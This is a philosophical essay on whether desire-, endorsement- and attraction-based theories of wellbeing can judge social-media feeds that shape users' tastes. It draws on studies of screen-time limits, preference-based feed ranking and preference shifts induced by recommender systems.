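There is good independent reason to require that desires be informed when people misjudge what they are getting, as with the mattress advertisement or an evening that runs much longer than expected, but no such reason to discount wants that people still have once they know the facts. Sobel mentions another possible argument, that accurate information makes a person's desires more rational and that rational desires have more authority. But someone can be rational and well informed and still want another clip.

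More information won't end the well-informed woman's conflict with herself. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives priority to the desires with which a person identifies more strongly. Much like Railton, he wants to avoid judging someone's life by goals that are completely alien to her own. His view would favor sleep if she identifies with wanting to sleep and not with wanting the next clip. But her approval of a desire is just another of her attitudes, and her desire for the clip may be stronger. Sobel notes that the philosopher Michael Smith has raised a similar problem about reasons for action: if desires are the source of our reasons, it is unclear why a desire about our desires should outrank whichever desire is strongest.

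## Reflective endorsement

Someone who knows exactly how her evening will go can still wish she wanted to spend it differently. Philosophers have described this wish in at least four ways and disagree about when a person endorses what she does.

### Wants about wants

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known description of reflective endorsement in a 1971 article, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt wrote that people want to do things, but also want to have some desires and be without others. He was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

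Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts in the same physical condition. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can meaningfully describe the force that moved him as not his own. The other addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. A wanton may plan cleverly how to get what he wants, but he never considers which wants he would like to act on. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be wantons to some degree.

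If the woman with the video app wants her desire for sleep to be the one that moves her, she is like the unwilling addict, and she watches another clip against her own will. The nurse who has just finished a hard shift is content to be moved by her desire to watch. A teenager who has never thought about his scrolling neither endorses nor rejects it.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means thinking it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. More often, people see some value in what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. A person's values are the aims and principles she would say make up a good life if she were calm and honest with herself. On this account, the woman can fail to endorse the next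 clip without thinking about her own desires. It is enough that she thinks sleep would be better and watches anyway.

Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth having but celibacy will be more fulfilling. The other thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work, so from his point of view he gives up nothing. The woman could likewise regard the clips as a harmless pleasure that keeps her up too late, or as a complete waste of time.

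Valuing need not conflict with appetite. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and that many would be uncomfortable with never feeling hunger and getting their nourishment from tasteless capsules. A fan of a serial may similarly value being hooked by it. People can therefore approve, on reflection, of momentary wants, including the pull toward the next episode.

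David Lewis thought that valuing something is desiring to desire it. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989), he says that values are the things people would tend to value under ideal conditions, that is, when imagining them as fully as they can. His theory therefore combines reflective endorsement with a kind of informed desire. It concerns values in general, but we can apply it to one person's good. The woman may then desire the next clip without valuing it, and value an early night that doesn't tempt her, as long as she wants to want it.

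Derek Parfit calls a preference global when it is about a whole life, or a part of one considered as a whole. He imagines choosing between fifty excellent years and an endless life in which every day is barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but a person could still prefer the fifty years. Ninety minutes of clips a night for fifty years adds up to more than three years, and the woman may well prefer a life with far fewer clips. She may also prefer some idle evenings to none. Both preferences are global because they are about the pattern of her evenings rather than the next clip.

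These accounts give different results for a man who stays up late on his phone, thinks this is unwise, and has never considered his desires, his life as a whole or any extended period of it. Only Watson's account implies that he acts against something he endorses.

### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used survey answers to build an alternative feed for each person in their Twitter audit. Participants had already said, for each of about twenty tweets, whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. The ten tweets with the highest scores became that person's stated-preference feed.

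Tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement feed, and readers' reactions to them differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from people on the other political side from the reader. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

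The happier reactions are not very surprising, since people rated each tweet and reported how it made them feel in the same survey. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show that anyone would be better off with it. The researchers also had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and civil tweets from the other side may have been rare among them. When they broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

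Still, the result counts against the idea that people favor their own political side only on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. On reflection, people may reject a bias toward their own race or religion but keep one toward their own politics. A feed that follows these preferences could be good for the reader but bad for public debate. The harm to public debate would not be an objection to a theory of wellbeing, which concerns only what is good for the reader.

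The survey asked people which tweets they wanted to see, but it didn't ask which desires they wanted to have. Someone might want to see every tweet that flatters her side and still wish she were more curious about the other side.

### Limits on tomorrow's scrolling

In a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to act on their considered preferences. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final sample installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

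The researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for any app on their phones. A new or changed limit took effect only the next day. Most people who reached a limit could still get more time, some immediately and others after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes. The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps.

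Participants received no reward for setting limits, but 89% of those who could set them chose, at some point, limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Their limits would have cut their phone use by 53 minutes a day if they had always stuck to them, but they often gave themselves more time. About half the time they saved went to other apps.

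The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. People who had been eligible for it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the first three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. Suppose that *u(x)* is the value that a person, thinking about it beforehand, places on spending *x* hours on the apps. When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were:

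u(x) + γx

Here γ is the temptation, an extra pull for each hour that she would not have counted in advance. If γ is zero, she does what she would have chosen beforehand. Otherwise she uses the apps more, which strengthens the habit and increases her later use. By a conservative estimate, temptation alone adds 22 minutes a day. With habit included, the figure is 48 minutes, or 31% of all use. (This is roughly as if the 22 minutes led to another 12 through habit, those 12 to six or seven more, and so on.)

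Participants with neither limits nor a bonus predicted their own use fairly well, underestimating it over the following three weeks by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. The surveys made this easier by showing them their recent use of the apps and rewarding accurate predictions. But the error is small compared with the model's estimate of 48 minutes a day due to self-control problems. Most of these people seem to foresee those problems, like the woman who knows how her evening will go and watches anyway.

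Individual participants differed widely from the average. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The study took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. The surveys also encouraged people to set limits that matched their own ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues think the limits would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

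### One choice against another

The limits people set on their own screen time are harder for a defender of revealed preference to dismiss than their complaints about it, which might be mere talk. Setting a limit is a choice, and revealed preference gives no reason to trust a choice made late at night over one made at breakfast.

On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits on their own phone use for three more weeks. When they compared the bonus with a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less, even if it meant getting less money. These choices come close to what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, since participants were trying to change which desires they would act on.

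But setting a limit doesn't have to mean disapproving of a desire. The woman may set one only because she wants to be rested tomorrow. The model is also based on the assumption that what people choose in advance is the right standard and what they choose in the moment is a lapse. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model is based on the same kind of assumption, and the experiment does not show that this assumption is true.

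If we accept the assumption, designers can use it to test whether a feature is addictive or simply engaging. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is simply engaging if it entertains people in a way that makes them want to allow themselves more of it in the future. Both kinds can increase the time people spend on an app.

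People can overuse an app by this standard and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### What people think they should want

Surveys might record what people think they ought to want. A participant may say she wants to use her phone less because that seems the respectable answer. But people who set stricter limits also tended to report a stronger wish to reduce their screen time, so the survey answers were at least partly sincere. The Twitter answers don't look especially respectable, since people still chose tweets that attacked the other side.

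But someone can pay for a limit out of guilt. Paying shows that she is serious, but it doesn't show that the standard she wants to meet is her own. Watson describes people who were brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, and who may shrink from it even when they see no justification for staying married. He denies that they value staying married, because their aversion comes only from their upbringing. Similarly, someone who feels guilty about watching videos for an hour, but on reflection sees nothing wrong with it, doesn't value giving up the videos.

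In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposes an interview to separate people's values from rules they follow for some other reason. The interviewer asks what a person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice, and whether she would happily let a clone do the task if the results were the same. Someone who watches the road only to avoid a crash would gladly let the clone do it, but someone who values being open with her friends would want to do that herself. If the woman wants to read more novels but would be just as pleased if a clone read them and everyone thought she had, she probably wants the reputation of a reader.

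Edelman doesn't claim that such interviews could supply a recommender system with data at scale, and he admits that they demand more introspection and fluency than a click does. The answers also depend on when the interview takes place. Watson warns that a strong desire can temporarily color a person's judgment, so the woman may sincerely think at eleven o'clock that one more clip is worth it. Guilt could distort her judgment just as much at midnight, so breakfast is probably a better time to ask.

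### A night at the opera

A person can sincerely endorse something and still feel no attraction to it. Suppose a man badly wants to love opera. He buys a season ticket and is bored by every performance. A theory that identifies his good with what he desires to desire implies that the performances are good for him. But it seems more natural to think that *coming to love* opera would be good for him, and that being bored by it is not.

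Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The physician doesn't want to take the drug, and Frankfurt points out that taking it would not satisfy his wish to crave it. Similarly, a wish to want opera is satisfied by wanting opera, not by hearing it. A theory that counts the opera itself as a benefit therefore needs some further reason for doing so.

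The resonance constraint makes the problem worse. If nothing about opera attracts the man, it seems as foreign to his good as Ann's religion was to hers. A defender could answer that Railton requires only that a person find something compelling, which she can do without enjoying it. Watson adds that if someone never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, we would doubt that she really held it. So most of what people endorse moves them to some degree. But what moves them may be only a dogged disposition to keep buying tickets, which involves no more attraction than the urge to turn on radios.

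People can also endorse or reject a desire on a whim. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. If a man reads one sneering article and decides he would rather not care about football, it is hard to believe that this makes his team's next win less good for him.

### Where reflection gets its authority

Frankfurt's account faces a more basic objection. Watson argues that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The woman wants the next clip, wants to sleep, and wants to act on the desire for sleep. This description doesn't explain why her third want should decide between the other two. She could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, and not care which of them prevails. Adding a third-order desire would raise the same question about that desire.

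Frankfurt anticipated the problem and replied that a person can stop the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, after which no question about higher orders remains for her. Watson considers this arbitrary if it means only that she refuses to go further. If the commitment is what matters, she can commit directly to a course of action, such as going to bed, and she doesn't need wants about her wants. He thinks people usually deliberate by asking what is most worth doing, and if they decide on sleep, they then want their desire for sleep to win.

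Watson's view explains the authority of reflection better, because a judgment about what is worth doing is more than another motivation. But it is a problem for an attraction-based theory. If the woman judges that sleep is better, it seems she could be right or wrong. Her endorsement would then be evidence of what is good, which is Enoch's challenge again. If her judgment instead *makes* sleep better for her, it is unclear what she was trying to find out when she asked herself whether it was better.

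Lewis avoids this difficulty by treating valuing as a desire, but he has to answer Watson's question about why that desire should count for more than others. One answer might be that rationality requires it. Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, holds that a person is irrational if she believes that doing something is desirable but has no desire to do it. He also thinks that rationality can include a disposition to value what is truly valuable, and he quotes Lewis dismissing this idea as a way to "juggle terms". Even if Smith is right, his requirement doesn't settle the woman's case, because she believes that sleep is desirable and does desire it, but desires the next clip more.

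A better argument for reflection comes from the resonance constraint. Watson claims that a person cannot disown all her values at once, because she needs some of them as a standpoint from which to reject the others. She can, however, disown the pull toward the next clip and still be fully herself. Her values are therefore less likely to seem alien to her than her urges are. This is some reason to give her values priority, though any one of them could be a leftover from her upbringing that she would reject if she thought about it.

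But Frankfurt and Watson were writing about free will, and acting against your will isn't always bad for you. Suppose a man believes he should work every day of the year. One hot Sunday he gives in, goes to the beach with his sister and has a wonderful time. He was weak by his own standards, but it was probably his best day in months.

### Should endorsement replace liking?

The Sunday at the beach and the nights at the opera both suggest that endorsement shouldn't replace liking. The table shows whether each of three theories implies a benefit in these and similar cases.

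| Case | Only endorsement counts | Liking and endorsement are both necessary | Liking counts, and endorsement adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse enjoys the clips and approves of wanting them | Yes | Yes | Yes, a larger one |
| The man enjoys the beach but thinks he should be working | No | No | Yes |
| The man who wants to love opera is bored by it | Yes | No | No |
| A dog chases a ball with delight | No | No | Yes |

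The dog is a serious problem for any theory that requires endorsement, because animals can't reflect on their desires. Infants can't either, and Fanciullo used both to make a similar objection to strict versions of the resonance constraint. Adults also have many of their best hours without reflecting on them. A woman who laughs with a friend all evening isn't missing anything if she never asks whether she approves of it. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) warned that observing and judging our own desires divides us from ourselves and impairs our capacity for "untroubled spontaneity".

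The last column gives the most plausible answers, but it can't account for the woman who learned Welsh and values having read letters she didn't enjoy. The theory does better if it requires genuine attraction instead of liking, because knowing what was in the letters appealed to her. The opera still does the bored man no good, since only the idea of loving it appeals to him.

A desire theorist can let endorsement add to a benefit without giving it special authority, by treating a want about one's wants as one more want with its own strength. Suppose the nurse and the woman enjoy the same ninety minutes equally, and the clips are worth 27 to each of them. The nurse likes being someone who unwinds this way, which adds 10 and brings her total to 37. The woman hates being someone who can't stop, which subtracts 10 and brings hers to 17, before we count the lost sleep. Watson's objection doesn't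 apply here, because the theorist doesn't claim that the higher-order want should override the others.

The numbers are invented, but the *Digital Addiction* experiment shows that people can act more as they endorse without feeling much better. Among people who could set limits, the reduction in phone use that they said would be ideal shrank by 0.23 SD, so they were living closer to their own standard. Their subjective wellbeing rose by only 0.04 SD, a statistically insignificant change. For people with the bonus, the figures were 0.41 and 0.09 SD, and the improvement in wellbeing came mostly from better concentration. The limits therefore did people a good deal of good if only endorsement matters, but very little if only pleasant feelings do.

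Both results concern what users themselves endorse, rather than a designer's idea of a good feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people who saw the researchers' rankings reported slightly worse experiences than people who saw the usual ones.

Adding endorsement also makes it harder to find a counterexample to attraction-based theories. The critic needs someone who gets what attracts her and gains nothing from it. If the woman finds the clips flat and wishes she didn't want them, a defender can deny that she fits this description. The critic would do better with someone who finds each clip appealing, enjoys it, approves of wanting it and gives up nothing else for it. But it is hard to see why anyone would think her evening had done her no good, unless they objected to how she came to want the clips.

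## When the feed creates the attraction it satisfies

A feed that someone watches for hours a day could gradually change what she knows, what appeals to her, what she enjoys and what she approves of, and then supply content to match. Measuring liking or endorsement instead of clicks wouldn't satisfy a critic who objects to this, because the feed would have influenced those too. Economists and philosophers raised the same objection long before feeds existed.

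### Demons, grapes and shuffleboard

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. If the demons came uninvited, it would make sense to find him the shirts and the squash. But if he had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies were like the man who raised his own demons. Producers advertise to create wants for their products, and people also come to want what their neighbors have. He concluded that producing more may not increase a society's welfare, because the extra goods only satisfy extra wants.

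Friedrich Hayek, another economist, called this "a complete non sequitur". According to the Mises Institute (2025), he objected that Galbraith's argument would make humanity's whole cultural achievement unimportant. People want to hear string quartets only because others have written and played them. Hayek is right that a want can come from outside and still be worth satisfying. But Galbraith's narrower point is still a good one. If a company creates a want and then satisfies it, the customer's satisfaction doesn't show that she is better off than she would have been without either.

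The philosopher Christoph Fehige goes further. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman a pill that makes her want it to be red, and he doubts that we have done her a favor. On his view, an unsatisfied desire is bad for us, and satisfying it only removes that harm. This would explain why a feed does no good by creating desires and satisfying them. It also implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better than never having lived, which Fehige accepts but few people would.

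People also adjust their wants to what they can get. In the fable behind the title of Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016; first published in 1983), a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by his present wants, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his not wanting them doesn't seem to justify keeping them from him. Similarly, a man whose friends have all moved away might stop wanting company and settle happily for videos.

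The preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes an extreme case in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Anything we did would then satisfy them, so a rule to satisfy preferences wouldn't tell us what to do. A designer with complete power over users' tastes would be in this position, because users would come to like any feed they were given. But most people's tastes are not that flexible, and philosophers rarely dismiss adapted preferences altogether, as Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*.

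John Rawls complained in 1982 that people who accept a desire-based view must be ready to give up any conviction or loyalty if that promises more satisfaction overall. In Richard Arneson's example, an athlete dreams of Olympic success but will probably have mixed results. He could take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. If a good life is one with as much satisfied desire as possible, he should apparently take the pill.

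Brian Barry replied that a desire theorist can value satisfying people's existing wants without valuing creating new wants that are easy to satisfy. That seems right about the pill, but the distinction is hard to apply consistently. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems to benefit her, although she didn't want it before. And if the athlete does take the pill, a good game of shuffleboard will presumably benefit him. So satisfying an attraction can be good for someone even if giving him that attraction was a mistake.

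### A gadget that its buyer is glad to own

Heathwood similarly defends artificially aroused desires. Suppose a man buys a haircutting machine after seeing a late-night infomercial, is glad when it arrives, and stays pleased with it. Heathwood thinks the machine makes him better off, however manipulative the infomercial was. It would be paternalistic to deny this because we dislike how he came to want it.

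The purchase can still be bad for him all things considered, for example if he can't afford it. Heathwood explains talk of "inauthentic" desires in the same way. When people say someone doesn't *really* want a thing, or that wanting it conflicts with her true self, he thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of her other desires.

This works well for a single gadget, because the buyer has plenty of other desires that the new one could conflict with. It works less well if the influence continues for years. If an app slowly replaces most of a person's interests, the new desires may have nothing left to conflict with, and on Heathwood's account they would then be as authentic as any others. How serious this problem is depends partly on how much feeds change people.

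### What researchers have measured, and what they have simulated

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives some of the clearest evidence of lasting influence. People who switched to the algorithmic feed shifted toward conservative opinions, and 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts afterward, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But moving other users off the algorithm for seven weeks did not shift their views back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence continues after someone turns it off because people keep following the accounts it showed them. Studies that only turn an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier effects.

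The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take longer to change than opinions about current issues.

Changing how much hostility people see can also shift their feelings toward political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found this in a 2024 experiment that showed 1,256 participants more or fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days.

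These studies measured opinions and feelings about politics, not what people like or want to do with their evenings. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a music experiment that comes closer, in which Liang and Willemsen followed four randomly chosen groups of Spotify users for six weeks. Nudges led people to explore more at first. This effect faded, but some change in their listening profiles remained. The bonus in the *Digital Addiction* experiment also had a lasting effect, but that could reflect a habit rather than a taste.

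Most of the more alarming results come from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because a platform has more content for them. A system that maximizes long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. In their simulation, such a system drove users' preferences toward a single point, and one that optimized only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. But the simulated users changed according to a model taken from earlier work, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

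Simulations like this depend heavily on their assumptions about how people change, which modelers either take from existing theories or try to learn from data (*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, 2024). In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 software agents built on language models browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and they came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages. This reproduces the known tendency of people to prefer what they see often, but it is not further evidence that people behave this way.

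A feed can also change what people choose without creating any taste. Suppose the only cello music an app plays a woman is slow, and she enjoys it. She can't tell whether she likes cellos or slow music, and more of the same won't help her find out. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this kind of learning and shows how sensible learning with too little variety can produce choices that look as though someone is making up her preferences as she goes along. If the woman would love fast cello music, the informed-desire theory can already explain that her feed is failing her by keeping her ignorant. The harder case is someone whose tastes really have changed.

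### Finding oneself in a feed, or losing oneself

Sometimes a feed's influence seems to bring people closer to who they are. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown argues that being authentic involves at least two things: acting on desires you endorse, and understanding yourself well enough to know or form the right ones. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. When a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, she starts to realize that she wants to be a painter. The desire is just as much her own even though the question helped create it.

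Brown thinks recommendations can do the same. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If she had controlled her feed completely, she might never have seen them. Brown therefore worries that giving users more control could reduce their chances of discovering something about themselves.

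But people can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighborhood she lives in. She wrongly concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives to correct this. Brown recommends that platforms explain their recommendations so that people like Farah don't try to overcome a trait they don't have. Such explanations would help with false beliefs, but they give no reason to object when a user understands exactly how a feed has changed her and is pleased with the result.

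Platforms may also affect what people value by giving them numbers to pursue. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, doubts that apps simply control their users. He points out that people clicked on 44% of banner ads when they first appeared in 1994, but now click on fewer than 1%. He prefers the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a person starts with rich and subtle values, meets a simplified version of them, lets that version guide her decisions, and ends up with a worse life. For example, someone might join Twitter to make friends and gradually come to care mostly about her number of followers.

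Nguyen adds that values direct attention, so someone who values follower counts may stop noticing anything that would remind her what they leave out. White supports this with an experiment in which people learned to associate a color with winning money. The color slowed them down in later tasks where it was irrelevant. He admits that such tasks are not much like life online, so the experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

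It is also unclear why the last step must follow. If the woman still wants friends, her pursuit of followers frustrates that desire, and a desire theorist can explain why her life is worse. But if she no longer wants friends and is thrilled by every new follower, Nguyen's conclusion depends on the claim that rich values are better than simple ones, which a desire theorist need not accept.

### A contented man

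Suppose Owen is twenty-five, plays the viola in an amateur quartet, and sees the other players most weeks. He installs a video app. Over the next ten years, the app learns his tastes and also gradually shifts them toward the kinds of video it has most of. By thirty-five he watches for four hours every evening. The clips appeal to him, and he laughs at a lot of them. He knows how the feed works and how it has changed him. He can vividly remember playing in the quartet, but he no longer wants to, and he approves of how he spends his evenings. He sleeps well and gives up nothing else that he wants.

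Owen's case shows no gap between engagement and wellbeing. His engagement is high, and he would report a good mood, a satisfying life and no regrets. By the measures used in the experiments on feeds, thousands of people like him would all be successes. So the evidence about engagement and wellbeing can't show whether something has gone wrong in his life, and we have to judge the case itself.

The main theories of wellbeing judge it differently:

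| Theory | How well is Owen doing? | Was the change bad for him? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Well, because he enjoys his evenings | Only if he would have enjoyed the other life more |
| Desire theory | Well, because he gets what attracts him | Only if the other life would have given him more of what attracted him in it |
| Objective-list theory | Less well than he thinks | Probably, because he lost close friendships and making music |

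A hedonist counts Owen's pleasure in full, whatever caused it. The objection about created wants is therefore a problem for hedonists too, since a feed could give people a taste for whatever pleasures it can most easily supply. Fanciullo considers a version of hedonism on which pleasure in worthier things does more good. This version could assign less value to Owen's evenings, but it would need a way to judge which things are worthier that doesn't depend on how much he enjoys them.

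Heathwood's theory gives much the same answer as ordinary hedonism. He would probably add that Owen's life can be poor in other ways. He says that the life of the man who counts blades of grass lacks excellence, but that the man is not badly off for it and that we might harm him by making him stop. People want more than wellbeing for those they love, including achievement and good character. On this view, parents can hope their son won't end up like Owen without thinking that Owen is badly off.

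Some of the unease about Owen may also be moral. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that part of being a good friend is noticing when a friend is depressed, even if you can't do anything about it. If the quartet's cellist is having a terrible year and Owen hasn't noticed, he is failing her, however much he enjoys the videos. But if the other players were all thriving and had moved abroad, many people would still feel, on Owen's behalf, that he had lost something.

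An objective-list theorist can take that feeling at face value. Friendship and achievement are good for Owen whether or not he wants them, and he now has little of either. Most such theorists also think pleasure is good for people, so they can allow that his evenings do him some good.

The usual reply is that this treats Owen as the adviser treated Ann, by calling things good for him that don't appeal to him. But Owen once loved the quartet and could perhaps come to love it again. If the resonance constraint requires only that he *could* be drawn to what is good for him, friendship and music satisfy it. The constraint supports the reply only if it requires that a good appeal to him as he is now. In that case, a feed that changes what appeals to people also changes what can be good for them.

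### Where an attraction came from

An attraction theorist who thinks Owen has been harmed might count only attractions that developed in an acceptable way, but it is hard to specify which ways are acceptable. Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they aren't autonomous, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, complains that Elster never properly defines autonomy. Excluding all preferences that people form unconsciously would be too broad, because it would exclude wanting food when hungry and sleep when tired.

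Colburn suggests the problem is covert influence, which he defines as influence the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox can't think the grapes are sour while understanding that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. By contrast, someone who knows she can't afford concerts might deliberately learn to love recordings. Her circumstances also shaped her preference, but she can know this and still prefer recordings.

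Colburn's test wasn't devised for feeds, but it could exclude some of the attractions they create. A man might believe he admires a commentator for her insight, when he admires her only because the app has shown her to him every day for a year. If he couldn't go on admiring her after learning this, the test would count against his preference. But Owen passes the test, because he knows how the app changed him and is still content.

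The test also concerns autonomy, and we need a further argument to draw conclusions about wellbeing from it. A desire theorist could say that people want to decide for themselves what to care about, so covert influence frustrates one of their desires. That keeps the theory based on attraction, but covert influence would then be bad only for people with that desire, and a feed might weaken that desire along with others. If the theorist says instead that autonomy is good even for people who don't care about it, then something other than attraction makes it good, and the theorist has in effect accepted an objective list that includes autonomy.

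A stricter test might exclude Owen's attractions because a company created them for profit. But a music teacher also earns a living by getting people to love something. We would also need a standard other than attraction to say that the teacher leads her pupils toward something better and the app led Owen toward something worse. Brown relies on such a standard too when he says that a person should form desires from an idea of what flourishing would be for her in particular.

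### What he would have wanted otherwise

The other repair compares Owen with how he would have been without the app, whatever the history of the attraction. Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for engineers. They estimate how a user's preferences would have changed if the system had recommended things at random, and call this the natural shift. They then value everything the user chose on the real system by his current preferences and by his natural ones, and treat a large difference as a warning.

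Suppose Owen watches ten clips and values each at 5. If he had spent those years with random recommendations, he would have valued the same clips at 2 each. The difference in total value is 50 − 20 = 30. By this sort of measure, the long-run engagement system in the simulation scored 35% worse than the system that considered only the next choice, which in turn scored 40% worse than a system designed to avoid large shifts.

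But the measure detects any change. If a good teacher helps a boy value ten Bach pieces at 5 each when he would otherwise have valued them at 2 each, the difference is also 30. Carroll and colleagues know that their method will flag harmless changes, and they offer it as a cautious way to find systems that need a closer look. That is reasonable for an engineer, but a theory of wellbeing has to distinguish the teacher from the app.

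The result also depends on which alternative we compare the feed with. Random recommendations are only one; Owen might also have had no app, a chronological feed or a job in another city. Each would have given him somewhat different tastes, and none would have left him free from influence. Even if we could choose one, it isn't obvious why the tastes it would have given him should count for more than the ones he has. If we choose the life in which he stays in the quartet because it would have given him *better* tastes, we are again using a standard that doesn't come from attraction.

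Heathwood's example of twins suggests a comparison that avoids this. One twin loves Muzak, bland elevator music, and the other loves Mozart, and both hear plenty of what they love. If they want their music equally, an hour of it does them equal good. But the Muzak lover may get bored sooner, or never want anything as intensely as his brother does, and then his desires are worse by the standard of satisfaction alone. (Heathwood adds that someone who can never afford concert tickets may be better off loving Muzak.) Owen can be worse off in the same way if videos gradually stop appealing to him and he has nothing else to enjoy, or if nothing on the app ever appeals to him as much as a good night with the quartet did.

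This comparison uses no standard except attraction, but it won't always favor the quartet. Amateur players have bad nights and argue, and a good enough feed might give Owen more of what attracts him than the quartet could. A theorist who relies only on attraction would then have to conclude that the app was good for him.
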